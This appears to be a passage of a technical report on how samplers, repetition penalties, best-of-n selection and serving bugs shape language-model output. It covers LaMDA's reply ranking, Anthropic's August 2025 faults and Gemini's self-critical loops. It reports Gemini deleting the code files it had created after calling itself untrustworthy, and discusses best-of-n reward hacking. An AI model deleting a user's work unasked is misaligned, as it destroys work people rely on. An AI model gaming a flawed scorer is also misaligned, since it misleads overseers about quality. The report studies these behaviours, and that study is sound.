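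When Hollows set the two penalties to equal strength, both gave valid JSON in all 48 outputs of a small test. The new penalty therefore avoids broken JSON mainly because it can't reach the strengths that break it, though it does make a setting's effect independent of an arbitrary constant. Hugging Face's library already uses both versions. Its beam search has penalised log-probabilities since at least 2020, while its greedy decoding and sampling penalise raw logits.

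Presence and frequency penalties also avoid the zero-point problem. Hollows describes them as immune to the JSON problem too, but the paper's JSON tests compare only the two multiplicative versions. Judging by the arithmetic, a frequency penalty could do the same damage. At $\alpha = 0.3$, a quotation mark that has appeared 20 times loses 6 from its logit, more than the 4.6 that a multiplicative penalty of 1.3 takes from a logit of 20. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in long reasoning, where common words appear so often that the frequency penalty eventually rules them out and the text breaks down.

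### Penalising repeated passages

Ginart and colleagues' own proposal, the LZ penalty, takes account of repeated passages as well as repeated tokens. It borrows from LZ77, a compression method that replaces a repeated passage with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence. For each possible next token, the sampler calculates how many bits $\Delta$ the token would add to the compressed text, then changes the logit to

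$$z' = z + \alpha\,\Delta.$$

Tokens that are easy to compress gain less, so they become less likely relative to the others. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a window of about 500, a token absent from the window adds 17 bits. One that last appeared $\delta$ tokens ago adds $\log_2 \delta$ bits, and one that continues a repeated passage adds between −1 and 0 bits. Ginart and colleagues multiply these values by $\alpha = 0.15$, so an absent token gains 2.55 and a token that continues a long repeated passage loses up to 0.15.

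They tested this on QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, using AIME math problems and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Loops almost disappeared, even under greedy decoding, and accuracy didn't fall. The best multiplicative penalties still left loops in up to about 4% of responses at low temperatures. The extra calculation slowed a 32-billion-parameter model by 0.03%.

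At these settings, the LZ penalty can change the logit gap between two tokens by at most 2.7, so an unseen runner-up can't overtake a repeated token that is more than about 15 times as probable. The penalty therefore probably works by preventing loops from forming, and it should do little once a loop is established.

Ginart and colleagues didn't test the LZ penalty on JSON, so we can't conclude from their results that it is safe there. The penalty adds 0.3 to the score of a quotation mark that last appeared four tokens ago and doesn't continue a repeated passage, which is 2.25 less than it adds to an absent token. Ginart and colleagues expect worse results when the user wants repetition, such as the letter "a" 100 times.

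DRY, a repetition penalty popular among people who run models on their own computers, lowers the logit of any token that would extend a repeated passage. For a passage of $M \ge 2$ tokens, it subtracts $0.8 \times 1.75^{M-2}$ by default, which is 4.3 for five tokens and 70 for ten. To protect formatting, DRY stops measuring a passage at any newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, and it never penalises those marks themselves.

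Chen and Wang found that this exception also lets loops continue. JSON contains so many of these marks that the repeated passages DRY measures stay short, which keeps the penalty small. In their tests on six models, all 199 loops that continued despite DRY had at most seven tokens between consecutive marks. Removing the exception ended the loops but reduced the share of valid JSON outputs from Qwen3-4B from 31% to 18%. DRY also lowered accuracy on two sets of maths problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations reuse the same expressions.

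Their alternative bases the penalty on how many times the last 24 tokens have already appeared followed by the same token, regardless of the length of the repeated passage. The penalty begins at the second such occurrence and triples with each further one. With this method, only 1 of 1,800 structured outputs from five models looped until the length limit, and accuracy on the maths problems returned to its level without DRY. But when users asked for exact copies, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 76 of 160 attempts and Llama-3.1-8B in 62, compared with 126 and 120 under their default settings.

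### Which programs apply a penalty by default

Hollows found the multiplicative penalty in twelve programs besides Hugging Face's library, vLLM and llama.cpp. One of them, Ollama, which many people use to run models on their own computers, applied it by default at 1.1 as of July 2026, and a copy of Ollama's documentation gives the same value. To rerun a prompt without the penalty, an Ollama user therefore has to set it to 1. Hollows measured the drop on HumanEval in other software, so the drop in Ollama could be larger or smaller.

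llama.cpp had the opposite problem in the version that Hollows tested. Its documentation says that setting the penalty's window to −1 applies the penalty to the whole context, but the program changed −1 to 0, which turned the penalty off. A user could therefore report a loop that occurred "with a repetition penalty of 1.3" when the sampler had applied none.

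## Answers chosen from several candidates: LaMDA and best-of-n

Best-of-n selects among finished answers, whereas a repetition penalty acts on one token at a time. The model generates $n$ answers to the same prompt, and the user sees only the one that the scorer ranks highest. This doesn't change the network, but users may see a behaviour far more or far less often than the network produces it.

Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt in 10% of its answers, and the scorer ranks every refusal above every helpful answer. The user then gets a refusal unless all $n$ answers are helpful. If a behaviour has probability $p$ in a single answer and the scorer always prefers it, the user sees it with probability

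$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each of 16 answers independently has a 10% chance of being a refusal, and the scorer always ranks refusals first, the user gets a refusal with probability $1-0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. If the scorer always ranks refusals last, the user gets one only when all the answers are refusals, which has probability $p^n$ for $n$ answers that each have probability $p$ of being a refusal.

| Rate in single answers | Scorer | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
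|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | always prefers it | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | always prefers it | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 90% | always ranks it last | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |

If the scores are independent of whether an answer is a refusal, the refusal rate stays at $p$ for any $n$. Larsen measured refusals on single answers, so those rates wouldn't apply to a service that selects among several.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give a formula that covers every case in which no two answers tie. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single answer scores no higher than answer $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of $n$ answers scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ do, so best-of-n delivers $y$ with probability

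$$F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

The formula shows that selection can almost eliminate a behaviour even if it doesn't score especially badly. Suppose refusals make up 10% of answers and sit in the middle of the ranking, with 45% of answers below them and 45% above. With 16 candidates, the user gets a refusal with probability $0.55^{16} - 0.45^{16}$, or about 0.007%, because at least one candidate almost always scores higher than a refusal.

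### How far selection moves the distribution

Researchers usually summarise the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each delivered answer, they take the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made it, then average over delivered answers. The standard formula for best-of-n is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 1.8 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for 16 answers and 3.2 for 64.

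To derive this, give each answer a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, so that single answers spread evenly over the interval. The best of $n$ then has density $nu^{n-1}$, so selection makes an answer at the very top $n$ times as probable. Over delivered answers, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so $\log(nu^{n-1}) = \log n + (n-1)\log u$ averages $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

The formula is exact in this idealised case, where the ranks are continuous and the same answer never comes up twice. A real network has a finite set of possible answers, and Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is then an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when every answer is very improbable. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, for example, the error at $n=16$ is at most 0.0005 nats. With two equally likely answers, such as "yes" and "no", the true divergence does not exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however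 large $n$ becomes.

The formula depends on $n$ but not on the scorer. In the idealised case, a scorer that always ranks refusals highest and one that always ranks them lowest both move the distribution by 1.8 nats at $n=16$. A KL figure therefore doesn't show which behaviours became more common.

### How LaMDA chose its replies

Google's LaMDA, a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters, is an unusually well-documented example of selecting a reply from several candidates. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes two selection procedures. In one, the version trained only to predict the next token generated 16 candidate replies using top-k sampling with k = 40, then returned the one with the best score based on its probability and length. The paper gives the figure of 16 only for this version.

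The fine-tuned LaMDA first discarded candidates whose estimated safety fell below a threshold. It then ranked the rest by

$$3P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

and delivered the top one. A sensible reply makes sense in context, a specific one responds to this conversation in particular, and an interesting one is likely to catch someone's attention or is unexpected, witty or insightful. The paper doesn't state the safety threshold or the number of candidates for this version, though it suggests adjusting thresholds for different applications.

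The same network generated the candidates and rated them. To rate a reply, the program added a word such as "SENSIBLE" after it and read the network's probability for a rating of 1. Google had fine-tuned the network to predict crowdworkers' ratings. LaMDA's tendency to choose interesting replies therefore came partly from its weights, while the factor of 3 and the safety threshold were settings outside the network.

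Invented numbers show how the ranking could affect what LaMDA appears to believe. Suppose a user asks whether it has feelings, and there are two candidates:

| Candidate | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, I'm a language model." | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.55 |
| "Yes, joy is like a warm glow." | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.15 |

The second reply wins even though the network gives it a lower sensibleness score. It would lose if that score were below 0.65. The ranking could therefore favour or suppress claims of feelings, depending on the sensibleness scores the network gave them, which Thoppilan and colleagues don't report.

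They also don't separate the effect of selection from that of training. The next table compares crowdworkers' judgments of the largest model before and after fine-tuning for quality and safety.

| Replies judged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 94.6% |

Between the two columns, Google changed the ranking rule, added the safety filter and trained the network on 800,000 dialogue turns that had passed the network's own ratings. The paper gives no results for the fine-tuned network without selection, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the weights and how much from the ranking.

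The safety result also shows why the formula $p^n$ can underestimate how often unsafe replies get past a filter. If 12% of candidates were unsafe on every prompt and the filter never made a mistake, even with only four candidates the chance that all were unsafe would be 0.02%. But 5.4% of the fine-tuned model's replies were unsafe. The filter must have missed some unsafe replies, or almost all the candidates for some prompts must have been unsafe.

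### What LaMDA's dialogues reveal about its network

A delivered reply shows that the network can produce it, but is poor evidence of how often the network does so. Suppose half of LaMDA's replies to a question show some behaviour, and the system chose each from 16 candidates. The network produces the behaviour in only 4.2% of candidates if the ranking always favours replies that show it, and in 95.8% if the ranking always puts them last. A reader who sees only the chosen replies can't tell where in this range the network's rate falls.

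Selection can have a much larger effect over a whole conversation, because each chosen reply becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose the network writes a certain kind of reply with probability 10% at every turn, and the scorer always gives that kind the highest score. The probability of ten such replies in a row is one in 10 billion without selection and 13% with best-of-16 at each turn. Both figures are higher if each such reply also makes the next one more likely.

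Some features of the published dialogues came from rules that Google added for a demonstration. When LaMDA recommended music, Google ranked replies containing YouTube links higher, so those links are weak evidence that the network itself tended to link to YouTube. Thoppilan and colleagues also describe the demonstration's example transcripts as cherry-picked, so people also selected which dialogues to show.

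LaMDA's replies could also include facts from outside the network. In one exchange about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the draft reply claimed that she had inspired the painter Miró, which the dates make implausible. LaMDA then generated search queries and replaced the claim with a fact from the results, that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement, so the final reply showed no sign of the error.

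These difficulties are relevant to the best-known LaMDA dialogue. In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that his chats with LaMDA had persuaded him it was sentient (Axios, *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims*, 2022). Google said he was mistaken and placed him on paid leave. In the transcript he published, LaMDA's replies describe joy, loneliness and a fear of being turned off. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), Lemoine says that he and a collaborator combined several sessions and edited some of their own prompts but never LaMDA's replies.

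Lemoine's introduction doesn't mention whether the safety filter or the ranking was active. In Mind Matters News' *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience* (2023), he said the system was LaMDA 2 and its language model was one of many components. He also claimed that LaMDA comprised all of Google's AI, which doesn't match the published design. A news article, *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, describes LaMDA as replying with its highest-rated response, but Google didn't always run the full procedure. For example, people who talked to LaMDA to help collect safety data used a version without safety filters. So it is unclear whether selection made the replies about feelings more common in Lemoine's sessions, less common, or neither.

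### When more candidates make answers worse

A scorer only approximates what the operator wants, so choosing the highest score also favours answers that the scorer overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the resulting loss in quality using reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on its labels, used them to select answers from a GPT-3 model, and scored the selected answers with the large one.

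As $n$ grew, the true score rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the true gain from best-of-n followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, the gain is 0.80 at $n=16$ and peaks at 0.83 near $n=43$. It then falls to 0.66 at $n=1{,}000$ and disappears near $n=180{,}000$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed it with an experiment that went up to 60,000.

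The size of the model writing the answers had little effect on when the decline began. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true scores at almost the same KL divergence. Larger scorers, and scorers with more training data, produced better results. This suggests that the scorer was the main source of the problem, although the experiment used older models and an artificial judge.

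Random errors in the scorer aren't enough to explain a decline. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then answers with higher scores are still better on average. When quality and noise vary equally, half of any apparent improvement is real. The scorer's errors must therefore get worse at the top of the ranking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the decline to unusual answers. A larger $n$ produces more answers unlike those in the scorer's training data, and some of them score highly for reasons unrelated to quality.

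Recent work has found the same pattern on tasks with objectively correct answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rises and then falls as $n$ increases. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) found the same rise and fall in accuracy, but a more cautious selection method avoided the decline. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), an earlier study by Dubois and colleagues found that performance fell after only 16 candidates when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, which is about the rate at which real annotators disagree.

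One remedy is to rely less on the single highest score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing one of the $n$ answers at random, much as a sampler draws a token from the model's logits. A temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. A low temperature gives ordinary best-of-n, and a high one makes the choice almost independent of the scores.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots. In one condition, the soft version raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The same network proposed the candidate actions in both cases, so the improvement came from the selection rule.

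A scorer that is always right, such as a program that checks a sudoku solution, doesn't have this problem, so generating more candidates only increases the chance of returning a correct answer.

### Selection in published test results

Developers also generate several answers in parallel when they test models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists results reported as pass@12 for hacking exercises and consensus@32 for multiple-choice questions about biological risks. Pass@12 counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. Consensus@32 takes the most common of 32 answers.

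Pass@12 has the same formula as best-of-n with a perfect scorer. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has a pass@12 rate of 72%, but a user who tries once succeeds 10% of the time. Voting has the opposite effect on rare answers. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, the rarer one wins a vote among five samples less than 1% of the time.

These figures describe test procedures, so they don't show that the same companies' public services select among parallel answers. LaMDA's paper is similarly limited as evidence about a product, since its authors call it a recipe for building production-ready versions. Users of a chat service usually can't tell whether a reply was the only one generated or was chosen from several.

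### Does selection only reveal what the network can do?

Best-of-n selects only from answers that the network wrote, so it can't deliver one to which the network and sampler give zero probability. It can make a particular answer more likely, but only by a factor of at most $n$. If a single answer has a one-in-a-million chance of containing some behaviour, best-of-16 can raise that to at most 16 in a million.

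However, a language model can produce almost any text, including confessions, threats and nonsense, because the softmax gives every token some probability unless truncation removes it. Most questions about behaviour concern frequency, such as how often the model refuses or makes things up, and choosing among candidates can change frequency enormously. Users would see a quirk as a curiosity if it appeared in 1% of single answers, but as typical of the model if selection raised that to 47%. At the largest $n$ in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a behaviour that the scorer rates highest could go from one in 60,000 single answers to 63% of delivered answers.

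The objection is stronger for LaMDA because the same network wrote and rated the candidates, so the delivered reply depends on both what the network could write and what it rated highly. But changing the factor of 3 in the formula could change which reply is chosen without changing any of the network's weights.

### Training a network on selected answers

Developers can also train a network to imitate best-of-n, which moves the effect of selection into the weights. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) did this in *BOND* to avoid generating $n$ answers for every request. They trained the network until the distribution of its single answers came close to the best-of-n distribution, and tested the method on summarisation and on Google's Gemma models.

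In the refusal example, a network that perfectly imitated best-of-16 would refuse 81% of the time, even when it generated only one answer and no scorer was used. Anyone who measured single answers would be right to attribute the high refusal rate to the network, although the scorer originally caused it. Repeating the process compounds the effect. Best-of-16 applied to the new network is equivalent to best-of-256 applied to the original, since each of the 16 answers is already as good as the best of 16. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes repeating this process as a way to improve the network further.

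LaMDA's training included a simpler version. Google used the network's ratings to filter 2.5 million dialogue turns down to the 800,000 mentioned earlier. Switching off the ranking would not have removed the influence of those ratings, because the network had already learned from replies selected using them. Beirami and colleagues name Meta's Llama 2 as another model whose developers fine-tuned it on best-of-n answers.

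*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) found only marginal improvement from training a model on just the best of $n$ answers. It describes an alternative that also uses the worst answer, so that the model learns from the contrast between the two.

Training can also pass on a scorer's mistakes. When Gao and colleagues trained a network to maximise the scorer's rating, true scores rose and then fell, as they had with best-of-n. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), other researchers have found the same rise and fall when training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

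Another approach is to keep using best-of-n and train the network to work well with it. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) compared this with training on the best of 16 answers, using Gemma 2B, a small open model, on competition maths problems. Both methods improved best-of-n accuracy, but the training designed for best-of-n improved it more. A network trained this way can try a wider range of solutions, because only one of the $n$ answers needs to be good. Its single answers may then be less reliable than those best-of-n selects, so testing the network alone could underestimate the quality of the answers users receive.

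## Two service incidents of August 2025: Claude and Gemini

Bugs in the code around a network can distort a model's behaviour, as can penalties and scorers that work as designed. In the summer of 2025, users of two commercial services complained about strange output. Anthropic traced the problems with its Claude models to three separate faults, one of them in the step that selects tokens. Google called the problem with its Gemini models a bug and published no technical explanation.

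### Three faults in Claude

Complaints about Claude became common during August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, attributes them to faults that overlapped in time and affected different models.

| Fault | Models affected | Began | First fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September |
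| An optimisation gave wrong tokens a high probability | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| A compiler fault affected token selection | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September |

(Anthropic gives both dates for the start of the third fault.)

The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for texts of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made misrouting much more common, and it reached 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic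 doesn't explain why answers from these servers were worse, so an outsider can't attribute the poor answers to either the network or the sampler.

The second fault came from a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error. The sampler may have worked correctly on bad probabilities. Anthropic calls the fault an error during token generation, which doesn't specify whether the bad values were already in the logits or arose later. The Thai words disappeared when Anthropic reversed the configuration change, so Claude's training was not the cause.

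### How the sampler lost the most probable token

The third fault was in token selection. Claude's sampler uses top-p, typically with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, so it has to find the most probable tokens before drawing one. The calculation is spread over many chips, which complicates even sorting the probabilities.

Claude's network computes next-token probabilities as 16-bit numbers. The relevant part of a TPU works natively with 32-bit numbers, so the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Different operations could then rank different tokens as most probable. For example, probabilities of 0.4510 and 0.4505 both round to about 0.4512 in this 16-bit format. A 32-bit operation would rank the first token higher, while a 16-bit operation would treat them as tied and might pick the second. According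 to Anthropic, these mismatches sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

Anthropic had noticed the symptom in December 2024, when its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, the token greedy decoding should return. Engineers added a workaround for that case. In August 2025, after tracing the problem to the mismatch in precision, they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround.

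The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. The sampler found the most probable tokens with an operation called approximate top-k, which saves time by allowing small mistakes about the least probable candidates. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could miss the most probable token.

Dropping one of two nearly tied tokens does little harm, because the other was almost as likely. The harm is much greater when the dropped token had a large lead. Suppose the network gives four tokens the probabilities below and the sampler drops A. The probabilities of the other three add up to 0.10, so the sampler multiplies each by ten.

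| Token | Network's probability | After the sampler drops A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.20 |

B should appear once in 20 draws but now appears in half of them. Lowering the temperature normally makes text more predictable, but it can't restore A. At temperature 0.5, B's share would rise to 66%, and greedy decoding would choose B every time. The network's probabilities were correct in this example, with 90% on A.

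The fault could be rare and still spoil many answers. If it occurred at one step in 1,000, it would occur at least once in 39% of 500-token answers. Anthropic doesn't report the actual rate.

Anthropic confirmed the fault only in Haiku 3.5, where it rolled back the code on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports consistent with the fault. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too, as a precaution. Anthropic then replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, which was slightly less efficient, and moved more of the calculation to 32-bit precision.

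### Why the same prompt could work and then fail

The compiler fault depended on factors unrelated to the prompt, such as which operations ran before and after the selection step. The same prompt could therefore get a good answer on one request and a bad one on the next. Turning on debugging tools could also change the result, which made the fault hard to study.

Batch size can also change the output of a service that is working correctly, but this happens because of rounding and mainly changes the order of tokens with nearly equal probabilities. The top-k fault could remove a token no matter how much more probable it was than the others.

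Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests, manual spot checks and a trial on a small group of users. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An answer with one odd word in the middle can still reach the right result, and a benchmark that grades only the result would count it as correct.

Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Noise can hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and cuts their success rate from 80% to 40%. The overall success rate falls by only 0.32 percentage points, while the standard error on a test of 1,000 questions is about 1.3 points. The test would almost certainly miss the fault, even though the affected users would notice a large change.

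Users' reports were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic. It has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

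### Gemini's 86 repetitions

The Gemini incident is best known for a debugging session described in PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'*. A Reddit user left Gemini working on a compiler in the code editor Cursor and came back to a long log of failed attempts. Early on, Gemini wrote that it was "cautiously optimistic" about a fix. Two attempts later it called itself "an absolute fool". After several more it wrote "I am defeated", but it then made over 20 more attempts. In its final report, it called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and ever larger things, up to all possible and impossible universes, and then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

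*Incident 1173* in the AI Incident Database records similar reports from June to early August 2025. In a June example reported in Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025), Gemini wrote that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted and then deleted the code files it had created.

On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, replied on X to a post about the behaviour: "This is an annoying infinite looping bug we are working to fix!" He added that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". Kilpatrick had posted no follow-up when PC Gamer published its article. Digital Watch's *Google works to curb Gemini’s endless self-criticism* reports, citing Ars Technica, that the problem affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that updates addressing it were already out. Even if the figure is right, it averages over all Gemini traffic, so the rate in long, failing debugging sessions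 could be far higher.

The term "looping bug" is also ambiguous. In the Cursor session, Gemini kept attempting the same repair, and later it kept writing the same sentence. The first loop involves the program that runs the model's code and passes back the result, while the second could occur within a single answer. Kilpatrick didn't distinguish between them in his post, and neither explains why the text was so self-critical.

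### Why the text repeated

The repeated sentence looks like an ordinary loop. Before the loop began, Gemini had written a series of sentences that all started "I am a disgrace to", so the text contained the repeated words many times. In the networks that Xu and colleagues tested, such repetition made further repetition more likely.

The 86 copies don't show how much the sampler contributed. Plain sampling could have produced them if the network gave each repeated token a probability close to 1. If the probabilities were lower, a sampler that removed the alternatives could still have produced them. Nobody has published the probabilities or the sampler settings for this session.

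The general advice on repetition in Google's *Troubleshooting guide* fits both possibilities, though it isn't a diagnosis of the August incident. The guide notes that repeated text outside structured output can occur when Gemini is stuck on a request it can't resolve, which describes the Cursor session well. It recommends a temperature of at least 0.8, which changes the sampler, and instructions such as "Don't repeat yourself", which change the text that the network receives.

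The guide also lists repetition with no self-criticism or other emotional content, such as endless hyphens in tables and endless blank lines. In the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash generates repetitive text*, angusma reported that the model sometimes repeated the same text until it reached the token limit, but that sending the original request again worked.

### Why it was self-reproach

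Gemini can also criticise itself without looping. AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* describes Gemini 2.5 Pro in a long-running project with other AI agents. After a staff member explained that the agents' problems were mostly user error, Gemini recorded this as "The Great Misinterpretation" and wrote that the event had invalidated its "entire operational framework". The dramatic text doesn't repeat itself, so stopping repetition wouldn't have removed the self-blame.

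Engadget reports a commenter's guess, common at the time, that Gemini had learned this from programmers who complain about themselves online. That could explain where the phrases come from, but not why Gemini used them so much more than other models, which also learned from large amounts of human text.

Later research offers a partial answer. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models questions and puzzles, including some puzzles with no solution, and rejected the models' answers over several turns. They sampled 4,000 responses from each model at temperature 1 and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the distress expressed in each from 0 to 10. A second judge, GPT-5 mini, rated a sample of the responses and came within one point of Claude's rating on 78% of them.

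Only Google's models showed much distress. Over 70% of the eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or higher, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Gemini 2.5 Flash also criticised itself, apologising in one response for its "frankly astounding inability" to solve a puzzle, but unlike Gemma it stayed coherent. Temperature can't explain these differences, since the researchers used the same temperature for every model.

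To find out where Gemma's tendency came from, Soligo and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions trained further to act as assistants. They had each model continue reworded openings of Gemma responses. When the opening was neutral, Gemma's assistant version introduced strong frustration in 6% of continuations and its base model in 2%. The assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo, two other open families, did so in none. The base models of all three families behaved broadly alike. This suggests the later training increased Gemma's distress and reduced it in the other two, though the neutral openings came from only ten responses.

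Changing Gemma's weights provides stronger evidence. Soligo and colleagues used 280 pairs of puzzle responses to train it to prefer calm responses over frustrated ones. The share of responses scoring 5 or higher fell from 35% to 0.3%, including on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data, and test scores in maths and reasoning didn't fall. The temperature was 1 before and after training, so the change in the weights removed nearly all the distress.

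The preceding text still mattered. When the retrained Gemma continued responses that were already extremely distressed, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or higher. QwQ-32B had a similar limit when it continued its student's reasoning from a late point. After dozens of failed attempts and self-insults, a model may therefore produce more of them even if it rarely starts doing so.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) also found that repeated rejection increases expressed frustration and that training can reduce it. Four rejections of answers to ordinary requests raised the judged score by 4.25 points. Further training on calmly narrated maths solutions and examples of finding and fixing an error reduced the rise under rejection by 1.78 points. Soligo and colleagues, by contrast, found that training Gemma only on calm answers didn't reduce its distress, while training it on pairs of preferred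 and rejected answers did.

*Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* (Dhoot, Shah and Africa, 2026) calls Gemma's instability a natural failure in character training, the training that gives a model its personality. That is plausible for Gemma, but nobody outside Google can identify the step responsible, because Google hasn't released the training details. This explanation is weaker for Gemini. Google develops both model families and both show a similar tendency, but Soligo and colleagues could not retrain Gemini or examine its base models. They also leave open whether distressed text reflects internal states, role-play or patterns learned from human writing.

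### What each company disclosed

Anthropic gave dates, affected models and a mechanism for the token-selection fault, and published short code that reproduces the precision mismatch. Outsiders can follow the explanation from the compiler to the missing token, and it doesn't require any change to Claude's weights. They still have to take Anthropic's word for what happened on its servers, and Anthropic gave the share of affected requests only for the misrouting.

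Google's public explanation was Kilpatrick's short post. It shows that Google regarded the behaviour as a fault, but the evidence doesn't show whether the fault was in the network, the sampler or the program around them. A successful fix wouldn't have shown this either, because changing any of the three might have stopped the repetition.

Google also said little about a later problem, frequent looping in Gemini 3.5 Flash. In June 2026, the technology news site Nokiapoweruser reported that Google had found the root cause and released a new "export" of the model, without giving technical details. The export could have contained different weights, different code for running the model, or both.

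## How to test whether the network or the sampler is responsible

Google could change the weights and the serving code of Gemini 3.5 Flash separately, but its users couldn't. Anyone with this access can learn a lot about what causes a behaviour by changing one part at a time. The tests that take the least work should come first, because they show which of the more demanding ones are worth running.

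### Record the procedure and choose a comparison

The investigator first needs a complete record of how the system produced the text. This includes the version of the weights, the full input with any hidden instructions, the program and its version, every sampler setting as the program applied it, the order of the sampler's steps, the seed, the stopping rules and any scorer. The applied settings can differ from the ones a user requested. For example, one version of llama.cpp turned the repetition penalty off when users asked for the penalty to cover the whole context.

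If a rerun from this record gives the same output, the record is good enough to work with, but you can't yet tell whether the network or the sampler is responsible. If the output differs, either the record is missing something or rounding has changed the choice between nearly tied tokens.

The next step is to specify the comparison. "Why did the model loop?" could mean "Why did this network loop when another one, with the same settings, didn't?" or "Why did it loop at temperature 0 when it rarely does at temperature 1?" Both questions can be about the same transcript, but they have different answers.

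The investigator also has to decide which outputs count as the behaviour being tested. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025), a short paper on language models that simulate a coin toss, describes an observer who counts only the answers "Heads" and "Tails". A model that answers "H" half the time and "T" half the time fails this test, although neither its network nor its sampler is at fault. It passes once the observer accepts the short forms. The same error occurs when an automatic scorer misses a refusal that a repetition penalty has reworded.

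### Read the probabilities where the behaviour starts

The investigator can feed the saved text to the network and read the next-token distribution at any position without sampling. The most informative position is where the behaviour starts. Deep inside a loop, for example, a probability of 0.9999 on the repeated token mostly reflects the repetition already in the text.

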